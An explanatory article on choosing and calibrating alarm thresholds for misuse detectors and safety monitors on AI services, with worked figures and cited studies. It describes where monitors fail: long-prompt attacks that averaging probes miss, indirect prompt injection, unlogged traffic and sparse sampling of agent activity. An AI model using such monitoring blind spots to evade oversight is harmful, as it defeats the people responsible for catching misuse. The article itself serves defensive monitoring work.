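Engineers who manage bridges have a fairly good idea of what a false alarm costs. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) cites closure costs of up to $200,000 a day for a road bridge in the United States and £165,000 a day for a railway bridge in Britain. Its case study assumes €150,000 a day. If the estimated failure rate exceeds an accepted level after an extreme event, the operator closes the bridge for a week, at a cost of about €1 million, until it can be inspected.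 If a collapse cost €1 billion (a figure invented for illustration), closing the bridge would be worthwhile once the chance of a collapse that week exceeded about 0.1%.

These costs and probabilities change over time. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) therefore recalculates the threshold whenever new monitoring data arrive. The method simulates how the bridge might deteriorate and what the sensors would then show, and picks the threshold on predicted failure risk that gives the lowest expected total cost. It weighs the benefit of waiting for more data against the risk to traffic if the bridge collapses in the meantime. The paper proves that a threshold updated this way does no worse than any fixed one.

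### A fixed false-alarm limit

A company that can't agree on costs can decide instead how often it is willing to flag a harmless exchange. With this limit written α, as in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the problem is to

maximise D subject to F ≤ α

For a given detector, the answer is the lowest threshold that no more than a share α of harmless exchanges exceed. If harmless scores follow the normal distribution of the running example, this is

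τ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so a limit of 0.1% gives the threshold of 3.09 used so far.

The calculation requires only the scores of harmless exchanges. The company doesn't need the base rate or any examples of incidents, although without examples it can't tell what share of incidents the detector catches. Colombo and colleagues set each sensor's alarm threshold this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and used the costs to decide where to put the sensors. They suggest that maximising detection might suit applications where lives are at stake, such as inspecting airliners, while minimising cost might suit a factory trying to avoid downtime.

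A false-alarm limit also suits a company that wants to promise its users a limit on the average user's chance of being wrongly flagged. However, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a limit on the overall rate does not protect the worst-affected group, so a company may need to apply the limit to each group separately. For the cyberattack detectors described earlier, security professionals are the obvious group to check.

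The weakness of this procedure is that the threshold does not depend on how many harmful exchanges are detected for a given number of false alarms. If harmful exchanges in the running example became ten times rarer, the threshold would stay at 3.09, but each additional detection would come with about 8,500 false alarms instead of 850.

Some detectors cannot flag anything without exceeding a given false-alarm limit. One design that Pramod and colleagues tried gave its top rating to about a quarter of the harmless runs, so even flagging only the top-rated runs would exceed their limit of 10%. A detector with coarse scores needs checking for this before its detection rate is compared with other detectors' rates.

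### A review budget

If people read every alarm, their working time limits the number of alarms. For B false alarms a day among N exchanges, the threshold is

τ = Φ⁻¹(1 − B ÷ (N(1 − π)))

If reviewers have time for 500 false alarms a day, the service with 10 million exchanges can have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.005%. The threshold is then 3.89, and the detector catches about 19 of the 100 harmful exchanges. The reviewers also have to read those 19, but true alarms add little to the workload as long as incidents are rare. Pramod and colleagues argue that, in practice, companies base their false-alarm limit on review capacity rather than on a target for precision. They cite earlier work on monitoring AI agents in which reviewers could examine only 2% of all runs.

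The threshold then depends on staffing and traffic as well as on harm. If the service doubled in size and the review team did not grow, the threshold would have to rise to 4.06 and the detection rate would fall from 19% to 15%, although neither the detector nor the users had changed. A team that could read 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 500 would catch about 24 harmful exchanges instead of 19. A manager can compare those 100 extra reviews per extra detection with the cost of hiring.

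A review budget also needs slack, because the number of alarms varies from day to day. If false alarms were independent and averaged 500 a day, they would exceed 500 on about half of all days. Aiming for an average of 450 would reduce this to about 1 day in 100. Real alarm counts vary more. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a policy for fraud checks sent an average of 24% of events to human review on one dataset, but exceeded a 30% limit in 9% of the periods tested. On another dataset, the average was 46%, and the policy exceeded a 50% limit in 41% of periods.

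Reviewers can avoid overruns by reading the 500 highest-scoring exchanges each day, whatever their scores. Flores and colleagues treat such quotas as a separate kind of decision, because whether one item gets attention depends on how the others score. A quota works for later review but not for blocking a reply while the user waits, since nobody knows the day's top 500 until the day is over. It also raises the effective threshold during a wave of attacks, when there are more incidents to find.

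### Google DeepMind's weights

Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold for each of their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on validation data, which they kept separate from the training and test data. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. They explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts but can accept an occasional false alarm on a security question.

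The validation data contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts, so the weight of 2 played no part in setting the threshold. It counted only when they compared the finished probes on the test data. The threshold was the value of τ that minimised

5 × (1 − D) + 50 × F

This looks as if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and the two rates are shares of very different numbers of exchanges. In the running example, one percentage point of misses is a single harmful exchange, while one percentage point of false alarms is 100,000 harmless ones. Comparing this sum with the cost formula shows what the weights say about individual errors:

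M ÷ A = (5 ÷ 50) × (1 − π) ÷ π ≈ 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, weighting the false-alarm rate 10 times as heavily as the miss rate therefore still makes one miss count as much as about 10,000 false alarms. In the running example, this weighting gives the threshold of 2.27 and 117,000 false alarms a day.

With weighted rates, nobody has to know the base rate to apply the rule, which is to raise an alarm if L(x) > 10. The disadvantage is that the number of false alarms a miss counts for depends on the base rate, even when the weights stay the same. In a service where 1 request in 1,000 was an attack, a miss would count for only 100 false alarms. A company that copied Google's weights but had a different base rate would therefore value a miss differently from Google.

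Kramár and colleagues had first used a weight of 1 for missed attacks. They changed it to 5 because the lower weight led to very high miss rates, and published both sets of results. For the probe they chose for further experiments, the results on short requests were:

| Weight on missed attacks | False alarms, ordinary traffic | False alarms, security questions | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
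| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 0.21% | 2.0% | 16.7% |

On 10 million exchanges a day containing 100 attacks, the lower weight would produce about 49,000 fewer false alarms and miss 8 more attacks, or roughly 6,000 fewer false alarms per additional miss. This fits the conversion above. A miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms at a weight of 5, so the first row is better, but only as much as 2,000 at a weight of 1, so the second row is better.

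The weights also affect which detector looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than the chosen probe when misses had a weight of 5 (2.04% against 2.64%) and a higher one when they had a weight of 1 (1.32% against 0.88%). Test errors are not comparable across weightings, because the same yes-or-no verdicts from a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an overall test error of 2.21% under one weighting and 0.94% under the other.

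The best threshold also depends on how the errors are combined. In an early automated search for better probe designs, the same team minimised the largest weighted error instead of the average. The weights included 200 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 4 for misses, the same 50 to 1 ratio as in the 1:2:50 weighting. In the running example, minimising the average at this ratio gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25% and a detection rate of 58%, while minimising the larger weighted error gives 0.62% and 69%. The team also tried strict limits on the false-alarm rate, but found the results too confusing because they jumped whenever a probe crossed the limit.

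### Exchanges, sessions and accounts

Costs, limits and budgets all require a decision about what counts as one false alarm. If each harmless exchange has an independent chance F of raising one, a session of n exchanges has the chance

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

of raising at least one. At 0.05% per exchange, the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged real traffic, this comes to 4.9% for a session of 100 exchanges. For an account with 20 such sessions a month, it would be 63%.

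*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows, without assuming independence, that the chance of at least one false alarm in a session lies between F and n × F, here between 0.05% and 5%. If false alarms cluster in the same sessions, the chance falls below the 4.9% expected under independence, so fewer people get a false alarm, but those who do will get several.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how much the clustering of false alarms reduces the share of harmless episodes that get flagged. One AI agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, such as an access token, and a probe scored each call to the second agent's model before the agent replied. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. Episodes in which the second agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls, so if false alarms were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have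 had at least one. The actual figure was 59%, roughly what 17 independent calls would produce.

Whether to measure false alarms per call or per episode depends on what an alarm does. As Raghav explains, the rate per call gives the workload if each alarm sends one call to a reviewer. If an alarm stops the agent, the rate per episode matters more, because a single false alarm ends the whole task. The threshold for individual calls caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. A stricter threshold, which flagged about 1 in 20 of the episodes without a leak, caught 26% of the episodes with one.

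*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarms by the larger unit, counting one whenever a monitor flags any step of a safe sequence. In the running example, holding the false-alarm rate to 0.05% per session of 100 exchanges, rather than per exchange, would require a rate of about 0.0005% per exchange if alarms were independent. The threshold would rise from 3.29 to 4.42, and the detection rate per exchange would fall from 39% to 8%. A harmful session may offer several chances of detection, but these make up for only part of the loss if its exchanges resemble each other.

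False alarms add up in the same way across the sensors on a structure. Colombo and colleagues allowed up to 360 sensors on their plate, and any one of them could raise the alarm. If each sensor had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the noise were independent, all 360 sensors together would raise a false alarm in about 30% of checks.

The cost ratio changes with the unit too. Blocking one reply may delay a user by a minute, while suspending an account may stop a customer's business for a day. A ratio calculated for blocked replies is therefore wrong for suspensions, even if the detector and its scores are the same.

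### When nobody can put a cost on a miss

The main objection to the cost rule is that nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from the worst misses, such as failing to detect an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Guesses could differ by a factor of a thousand or more. In the running example, treating a miss as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 100 times, raises the company's false alarms from 720 to 117,000 a day.

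Every threshold implies a cost for a miss, even if the company never states one. If that cost were infinite, the only acceptable threshold would be one that flagged all traffic. A company that lets any exchange through unflagged is accepting some risk of a miss in return for fewer false alarms.

People can often agree on a range for the cost ratio more easily than on a single number. Flores and colleagues developed measures that average a detector's expected cost over only the plausible ratios, in response to a criticism from medicine that standard scoring rules also count ratios no doctor would consider. A range also helps with setting a threshold. Suppose a company agrees only that a miss is as bad as between 1,000 and 10,000 false alarms. If it sets the threshold for 10,000 and the true ratio is 1,000, its expected cost is 2.2 times the minimum. In the opposite case, its expected cost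 is 51% above the minimum. A threshold of 2.65, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3,200, keeps the expected cost at most 21% above the minimum for any ratio in the range.

Using a range of costs also shows which estimates deserve more work. When Colombo and colleagues cut the cost of false alarms to a tenth, the best sensor layout hardly changed, but lowering the cost of misses led to fewer sensors. The cost of false alarms mattered so little partly because each sensor's false-alarm rate was already fixed.

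A company can also work backwards, and report the cost ratio that its chosen threshold implies:

M ÷ A = (1 − π) ÷ (π × L(τ))

where L(τ) is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold. For the thresholds in the running example, this gives:

| How the company set the threshold | Threshold | Detection rate | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 false alarms a day | 3.89 | 19% | 77 |
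| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 850 |
| Weights of 50 to 1 on the rates | 2.80 | 58% | 2,000 |
| Weights of 10 to 1 on the rates | 2.27 | 77% | 10,000 |

People who can't say how many reviews it is worth doing to catch one harmful exchange may still know that 77 is too low. If the exchanges could lead to deaths, hardly anyone would defend missing one to save 77 reviews, and the company would have a clear argument for more reviewers or a better detector.

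Doctors use the same reasoning in decision curve analysis, a method that Flores and colleagues connect to the cost rule. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 10% is accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. The method divides the number of false alarms by this ratio and subtracts the result from the number of detections. At the threshold of 3.09, the implied ratio is 850, so the 10,000 false alarms offset 10,000 ÷ 850 ≈ 12 of the 46 detections. The net benefit is the same as catching 34 harmful exchanges with no false alarms. However, the implied ratio depends on the estimated base rate, so a company that underestimates the number of attacks will overestimate the ratio.

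Finally, a company can set different thresholds for harms of different severity, so that a few catastrophic cases don't determine the threshold for everything else. Suppose that 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges are minor misuse, and missing one of these is as bad as 100 false alarms, while the last is a catastrophic request and missing it is as bad as a million. The average is about 10,000, so a single threshold would be 2.27 and would produce 117,000 false alarms a day, mostly to avoid missing one exchange. With a separate detector for each kind of harm, the threshold for minor misuse could rise to about 3.8, with about 700 false alarms a day.

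The catastrophic requests would still need a low threshold, because the best threshold depends on the cost of a miss multiplied by the base rate. An equally good detector has the same best threshold for a harm that is 100 times as costly but 100 times as rare. Splitting the harms saves most when the specialised detector is also better at its narrower task. If it had a separation of 4, its best threshold would be 2.58, and it would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day and have a 92% chance of catching the catastrophic request, up from 77%. However, the company would catch only 21% of the minor misuse, which is acceptable only if that misuse really is minor.

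## Calibrating the threshold and checking that it holds

A company that has settled on a false-alarm rate still has to find the threshold that produces it. Real scores don't follow the running example's formula, so the company has to work from a sample of them. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the procedure is:

1. Collect a sample of harmless traffic and score it.
2. Set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the scores, so that 0.1% of them exceed it.
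3. Measure the false-alarm rate on harmless traffic left out of step 2, and the detection rate on known incidents.
4. Run the detector silently on live traffic, recording its alarms without acting on them.
5. Switch the alarms on and measure again.

The sample in step 1 doesn't have to be completely free of real incidents. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about one harmful exchange, which hardly moves a threshold set so that 100 scores exceed it. A company that wants a false-alarm rate of 0.001% has to be more careful, because its threshold depends on the one or two highest scores in that sample, and one of them may belong to a real incident. Reading the highest-scoring exchanges and removing any real incidents solves this and takes little work.

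Step 3 requires separate data because the threshold was chosen so that 0.1% of the original sample exceeds it, and that rate may not hold on other traffic. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their cyberattack probes using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding prompts. A threshold that keeps false alarms low on a different kind of data is more likely to keep them low when traffic changes.

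The silent run in step 4 covers the real mix of users and topics. It measures the share of all exchanges that raise an alarm, which is close to the false-alarm rate when incidents are rare. The run should last at least a week, since weekend traffic may differ from weekday traffic. Anthropic's silent run of its newer Constitutional Classifiers lasted a month. The alarm rate can still change in step 5, because users notice alarms that have consequences. If the system blocks a harmless question, the user may rephrase it and try again, which can produce several false alarms.

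### How large the samples have to be

In a sample of 10,000 harmless exchanges, the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate is roughly the tenth-highest score. Another sample of the same size would have a different tenth-highest score, so the true false-alarm rate depends partly on luck:

| Harmless exchanges in the sample | Threshold | True false-alarm rate, in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest score | 0.003% to 0.37% |
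| 10,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.08% to 0.12% |

On 10 million exchanges a day, the first row allows anything from about 250 to 37,000 false alarms.

The test in step 3 has the same problem. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a detector has a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 harmless items without a false alarm, because 0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If a detector raises no false alarms on 6,000 harmless items, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is at most 0.05%. If it raises none on n harmless items, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

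Measuring a rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. If a test produces k false alarms, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √k of the measured rate. A margin of one fifth requires 96 false alarms, and at a rate of 0.05% a test needs about 192,000 harmless items to produce that many. A service with 10 million exchanges a day handles 192,000 in less than half an hour, but a random sample spread over several weeks is better because half an hour of traffic doesn't represent the whole week or the customers who are asleep at that time.

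Known incidents are much scarcer. If a detector catches about half of 50 known incidents, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or 14 percentage points. The running example's detection rate of 46% could then be anywhere from 32% to 60%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 384 incidents.

All these figures are valid only if the items are independent. Exchanges from the same account tend to resemble each other, so 6,000 exchanges from 100 accounts give a less precise estimate of the false-alarm rate than 6,000 from 6,000 accounts.

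### Setting thresholds in the far tail

Conformal calibration, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, turns the percentile method into a guarantee. Suppose a team sets the threshold at the k-th highest of n harmless scores, and a new harmless exchange then arrives. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top k, so

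probability of a false alarm = k ÷ (n + 1)

To keep this probability at or below α, the team picks the largest whole number k that does not exceed α(n + 1). With 9,999 scores and a limit of 0.1%, k is 10. With fewer than 999 scores at the same limit, k is 0, so no score in the sample can serve as the threshold.

This guarantee is an average over all the samples the team might have drawn, and the table above shows how far a single threshold can be from that average. A more cautious team with 10,000 scores could set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. The true false-alarm rate would then be below 0.1% in 97% of samples. In the running example, this would typically raise the threshold from 3.09 to 3.29 and lower the detection rate from 46% to 39%.

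Conformal calibration works for any shape of score distribution, but its guarantee holds only while future harmless traffic resembles the calibration sample.

For a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the method needs at least 99,999 harmless scores. Extreme value theory can give an estimate from fewer, by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands showed in the 1970s that, for a wide range of distributions, the part of the tail above a high cut-off u has nearly the same form. Given that a score exceeds u, the probability that it does so by more than y is about

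(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

where σ describes how widely the excesses spread and ξ how slowly the tail thins out. If a share q of harmless scores lies above u, the threshold for a false-alarm rate α is

τ = u + (σ ÷ ξ) × ((q ÷ α)^ξ − 1)

In the running example, about 100 of 10,000 harmless exchanges score above a cut-off of 2.33. A fit to the true distribution above that point gives σ = 0.37 and ξ = −0.093. For a rate of 0.001%, the formula puts the threshold at 4.22, which is close to the correct value of 4.26, even though on average only one such sample in ten would contain a harmless score that high.

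A fit to 100 actual scores is less reliable because the estimate of ξ is typically off by about 0.1. If the estimate were 0 instead of −0.093, the threshold would be about 4.7, and the detection rate would fall from 10% to less than 5%.

The larger risk is that the tail changes shape beyond the range of the data. Suppose 1 harmless exchange in 20,000 comes from a group of specialists, and half of their exchanges score above 4.26. A sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of including none of them. Their false alarms would add 0.0025 percentage points to the rate, raising it to three and a half times the target, and the fitted curve would not show the increase. Extreme value theory therefore works better for a metric that varies smoothly, such as response time, than for a classifier whose highest scores on harmless exchanges come from a few unusual topics.

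### A clean test and what live traffic showed

Anthropic developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on several hundred synthetic prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

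These figures also imply that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. Every error was a miss, so the 3.8% of verdicts that were wrong were 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which means about 73% of all prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 puts an upper limit of 3.7% on the false-alarm rate. Even with 900 prompts, the limit would be 1.2%.

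The test was too small to support Anthropic's interpretation that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But harmless prompts about nuclear topics are harder to classify than most of what users write, so the false-alarm rate over all traffic was probably far below those limits.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of live traffic, where it did raise false alarms. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. Test prompts written before those events could not have covered them. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data rarely captures, though it judged the classifier still performed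 well.

### When traffic changes under a fixed threshold

When the threshold is in the far tail, a small shift in scores can greatly change the number of false alarms. If every score in the running example rose by half a standard deviation while the threshold stayed at 3.09, false alarms would increase from 10,000 to 48,000 a day. If every score fell by the same amount, false alarms would drop to about 1,700 a day, but the detection rate would also drop, to 28%. The company would notice the increase in false alarms within hours, but it could mistake the decrease for an improvement.

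Kramár and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they tested their probes on long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly program code. They had set the thresholds on short prompts, using the weighting rule described earlier.

One probe scores prompts by their most suspicious tokens. Each of its 20 scoring units takes the highest token score in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maximums. Its false-alarm rate was 1.12% on short ordinary prompts and 82.14% on long ones. A longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. If those chances were independent, a prompt 150 times as long would be enough to raise the rate from 1.12% to 82%.

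Another probe averages over all tokens, so a harmful request of a few hundred tokens hardly affects the score of a prompt with hundreds of thousands. Its miss rate rose from 13.69% on short attacks to 99.13% on long ones, while its false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts fell from 1.05% to 0.5%. A team that watched only false alarms would have thought the probe was doing well.

Setting a separate threshold for each range of prompt lengths can correct a shift that affects harmful and harmless prompts alike, but it requires a separate sample for each range. It probably wouldn't help the averaging probe, because a long harmful prompt and a long harmless one have nearly the same average. Changing the probe worked better. Kramár and colleagues chose one for further experiments that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. With a threshold set on short prompts, it had a false-alarm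 rate of 1.23% and a miss rate of 3.03% on long ones.

A move to a new product can also invalidate a threshold. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested detectors of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for an AI agent into an email, file or web page that the agent will read. They simulated four applications (banking, office work, Slack and travel booking), trained the detectors on two of them and tested on the other two. One threshold flagged 1% of normal content in the training applications. The other flagged 1% of normal content in the new application, and setting it required no examples of attacks. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each detector flagged in the new applications, as a median over six language models:

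| Detector | Threshold carried over | Threshold from the new application |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text filter | 38% | 87% |
| Standard probe | 80% | 87% |
| Probe with added training examples | 82% | 74% |

The text filter gave lower scores in the new applications, so the old threshold was too high for them. Setting the threshold on local traffic improved the filter's performance from the worst of the three to equal with the best.

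In the last row, the carried-over threshold caught more attacks than the local one. The probe and the attacks were the same in both columns, so this can have happened only where the carried-over threshold was lower, and there it must also have flagged more than the intended 1% of normal content. Setting the threshold on an application's own traffic keeps the false-alarm rate on target, but the detection rate may rise or fall as a result.

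Teams that keep a program's default threshold avoid the work of calibration but may have far more flagged items to check. Kale and Vishwanath's detectors pass suspicious content to a slower second check. At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probe sent a median of 315,000 out of every million items to that check, even in applications it had been trained on. Checking them at one second each would take 88 hours. A threshold that flagged 1% of normal content would have sent about 10,000 harmless items.

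Recalibration can't help if a detector ranks items badly in the new traffic. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, report each detector's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, read from its trade-off curve on each test set. This effectively sets a separate threshold for each test set with hindsight. Even so, a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa fell from detecting 74% of attacks on data like its training data to 34% on other sources. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf tool, caught none of the attacks at that false-alarm rate when the harmless prompts contained attack-like wording. The 74% is a rough figure because that test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm was a rate of 2.5%, and results varied considerably between three random splits of the data.

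A company can keep up with gradual changes by recalculating the percentile every day or week on recent traffic, but the threshold will also adapt to attacks. If harmful exchanges in the running example rose from 100 to 10,000 a day, a threshold that always flagged the top 0.1% of traffic would rise from 3.09 to 3.24. The detection rate would fall from 46% to 41%, and the total number of alarms would stay the same. Reviewers would notice only that far more of the alarms were real. A team that recalibrates automatically should therefore also record how many alarms the old threshold would have raised.

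### Estimating how many incidents a detector misses

Reviewers usually label only the exchanges that raised an alarm. In the running example, they would learn nothing about the 54 misses, so they could not tell a detection rate of 46% from one of 5% or 90%.

Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic works poorly as a check for missed incidents when incidents are rare. Only 1 unflagged exchange in 185,000 is harmful here, so reviewers would have to read about 550,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they read 3,000 and found nothing, they could conclude only that less than 0.1% of unflagged traffic was harmful, which would still allow nearly 10,000 misses a day.

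Audits find more when they concentrate on scores just below the threshold. Between 2.33 and 3.09 there are about 90,000 harmless exchanges a day and 29 harmful ones, or 1 in 3,100. To estimate the number of misses in such a band, a team calculates

estimated misses = harmful exchanges found ÷ share of the band read

If reviewers read a tenth of the band and found 3 harmful exchanges, they would estimate 30 in the whole band, though the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 88. The other 25 misses score below 2.33, among 9.9 million harmless exchanges, and only the sparse random sample covers that range.

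A stronger AI model can read far more than people can. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a detector at Anthropic that asks Claude, right after each response, to assess the safety of the conversation so far. They compared its verdicts with a stronger prompted classifier's. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

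These are rates of agreement with another detector, which may also miss harmful conversations. Suppose that every flag from the stronger classifier was correct but that it caught only 80% of harmful conversations. Self-assessment would then have a true detection rate between 62%, if it missed everything the stronger classifier missed, and 82%, if it caught all of it. The lower end is more likely when the two detectors use similar models, because they will tend to miss the same things. Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so the detection rate of those methods was lower than anyone could have calculated from the incidents they had found.

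When a company plants test cases, it knows how many incidents the detector should find. Anthropic's red-teamers, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, accidentally ran such a test on its nuclear classifier when they sent deliberately worrying prompts without knowing it was running. The classifier flagged the prompts. Unlike a test on stored prompts, a planted case also checks whether the request reaches the detector and whether the alarm reaches a reviewer. But planted cases cover only the kinds of misuse that testers think of, so the detection rate for real misuse may be lower.

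User reports include incidents that no tester thought of. Suppose users and outside investigators report 20 incidents, and the company finds from its records that 8 of them had raised an alarm. If the reported incidents are typical, the detection rate is about 40%, and there were about 46 ÷ 0.4 = 115 incidents in total, given the 46 true alarms. With only 20 reports, the margin of error on the detection rate is 21 percentage points.

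Reported incidents are often atypical. A fraud victim may complain, but someone who got help with a weapon will not. Reports are more useful for malfunctions, because the people who encounter them get annoyed and complain, as Claude Code users did.

### Traffic that never reaches the detector

A detector catches nothing in traffic it does not examine, whatever its threshold. If it examines only part of the traffic, its overall detection rate is

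share of incidents in the examined traffic × detection rate there

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a case in which the first factor was zero for an entire group of users. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or nearly 400,000 a day.

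The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges never reached any reviewer. The usual measurements (false-alarm rates, precision and audits of logged traffic) would not have revealed this, because they all leave out unlogged exchanges.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent through the platforms in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same infrastructure, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. Sonnet 5 will have missed some suspicious conversations too, so the 62 are not a full count.

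The breakdown also shows that hundreds of deliberately harmful test conversations passed through the gap without setting off the classifiers. Such tests reveal a gap only if someone checks that the expected alarms arrived. Another simple check is to compare the number of exchanges the service handled each day with the number the detector scored. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a gap of this size would show up as a 4% difference.

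In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the most worrying implication is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. Some gaps are deliberate, because examining everything with a large model is expensive. He quotes Anthropic's report on how it monitors its models for misbehaviour when its own staff use them. The monitors examine a large part of the work that AI agents do with common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other programmatic traffic that shows signs of tool use. They also sample 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently, and exclude some kinds of use altogether.

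If the monitor samples 0.2% of exchanges, a single harmful exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of being examined, and the detector may still miss it. Sampling works much better for repeated behaviour. If the same problem occurs in 1,000 exchanges, the monitor has an 86% chance of examining at least one of them, and an 18% chance even at a sampling rate of 0.02%. If a category is excluded from sampling, the chance is zero however often the problem occurs. Mowshowitz therefore recommends giving every output a small random chance of being examined, no matter how harmless it seems.

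## Improving the detector with staged checks and combined signals

Calibration only finds the chosen point on a detector's trade-off curve. To reduce false alarms at the same detection rate, a company needs a detector with a higher curve. The company can give the detector more of the conversation, average its scores over neighbouring tokens, or combine it with another detector that makes different mistakes. Thorough checks use more computing power, so companies often run them only on exchanges that a lighter check has flagged.

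### Reading more of the conversation

Running a program that scans a network for weaknesses is routine if the user is testing their own company's servers, but may be a crime if the servers belong to someone else. A detector that examines only the program has to treat both cases alike. In its 2026 system card (a public safety report) for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says context greatly helps distinguish defensive security work from attacks that use the same skills.

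Anthropic tested the effect of context on its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier to check the request and another to check the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the pair with a single exchange classifier, which works in three steps:

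1. It reads the request and can block it before the model answers.
2. While the model writes its response, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the request.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold at any point, the response stops.

Anthropic set the thresholds of both systems, the classifier pair and the exchange classifier, so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. On live traffic, the pair refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query in the exchange classifier as in the pair.

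Context may not account for all of the improvement. The exchange classifier checks responses with a larger model than the pair did, so it takes 50% more compute to run, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. But Anthropic did not train the exchange classifier specially for its new task. It used the classifier that had checked requests and gave it the responses as well.

The detector can also use context from other conversations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's monitoring covers a wider context for users it considers high-risk. Context can be unreliable, however, because users supply most of it and can falsely claim, for example, to own the servers.

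### Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens

A detector that can stop a response partway needs a score at every token, so one alarming word in a harmless answer may be enough for a false alarm. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore learns from averages:

average = sum of the last M token scores ÷ M

Suppose the detector averages scores over M = 16 tokens and the alarm threshold is 2. A single token that scores 8 among neighbours that score 0 gives an average of 0.5, which doesn't trigger an alarm. A passage of sixteen tokens that each score 3 gives an average of 3, which does. Without averaging, any threshold low enough to catch the passage would also flag the single token.

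The best window length depends on how long harmful passages are. Suppose that token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that a harmful passage of 40 tokens raises each of its scores by 2. A single harmful token then scores, on average, 2 standard deviations above a harmless one. Averaging over 16 tokens divides the noise by 4, which increases this separation to 8 standard deviations, and averaging over all 40 increases it to 12.6. A 400-token window also includes 360 harmless tokens, which reduces the separation to 4. In practice, neighbouring scores are correlated, so averaging helps less, but Anthropic found the same pattern when its probe performed best with a window of about 16 tokens and worse with much shorter or longer ones.

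In service, Anthropic uses a running average instead, because it requires storing only one number:

new average = a × latest score + (1 − a) × old average

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older scores fade.

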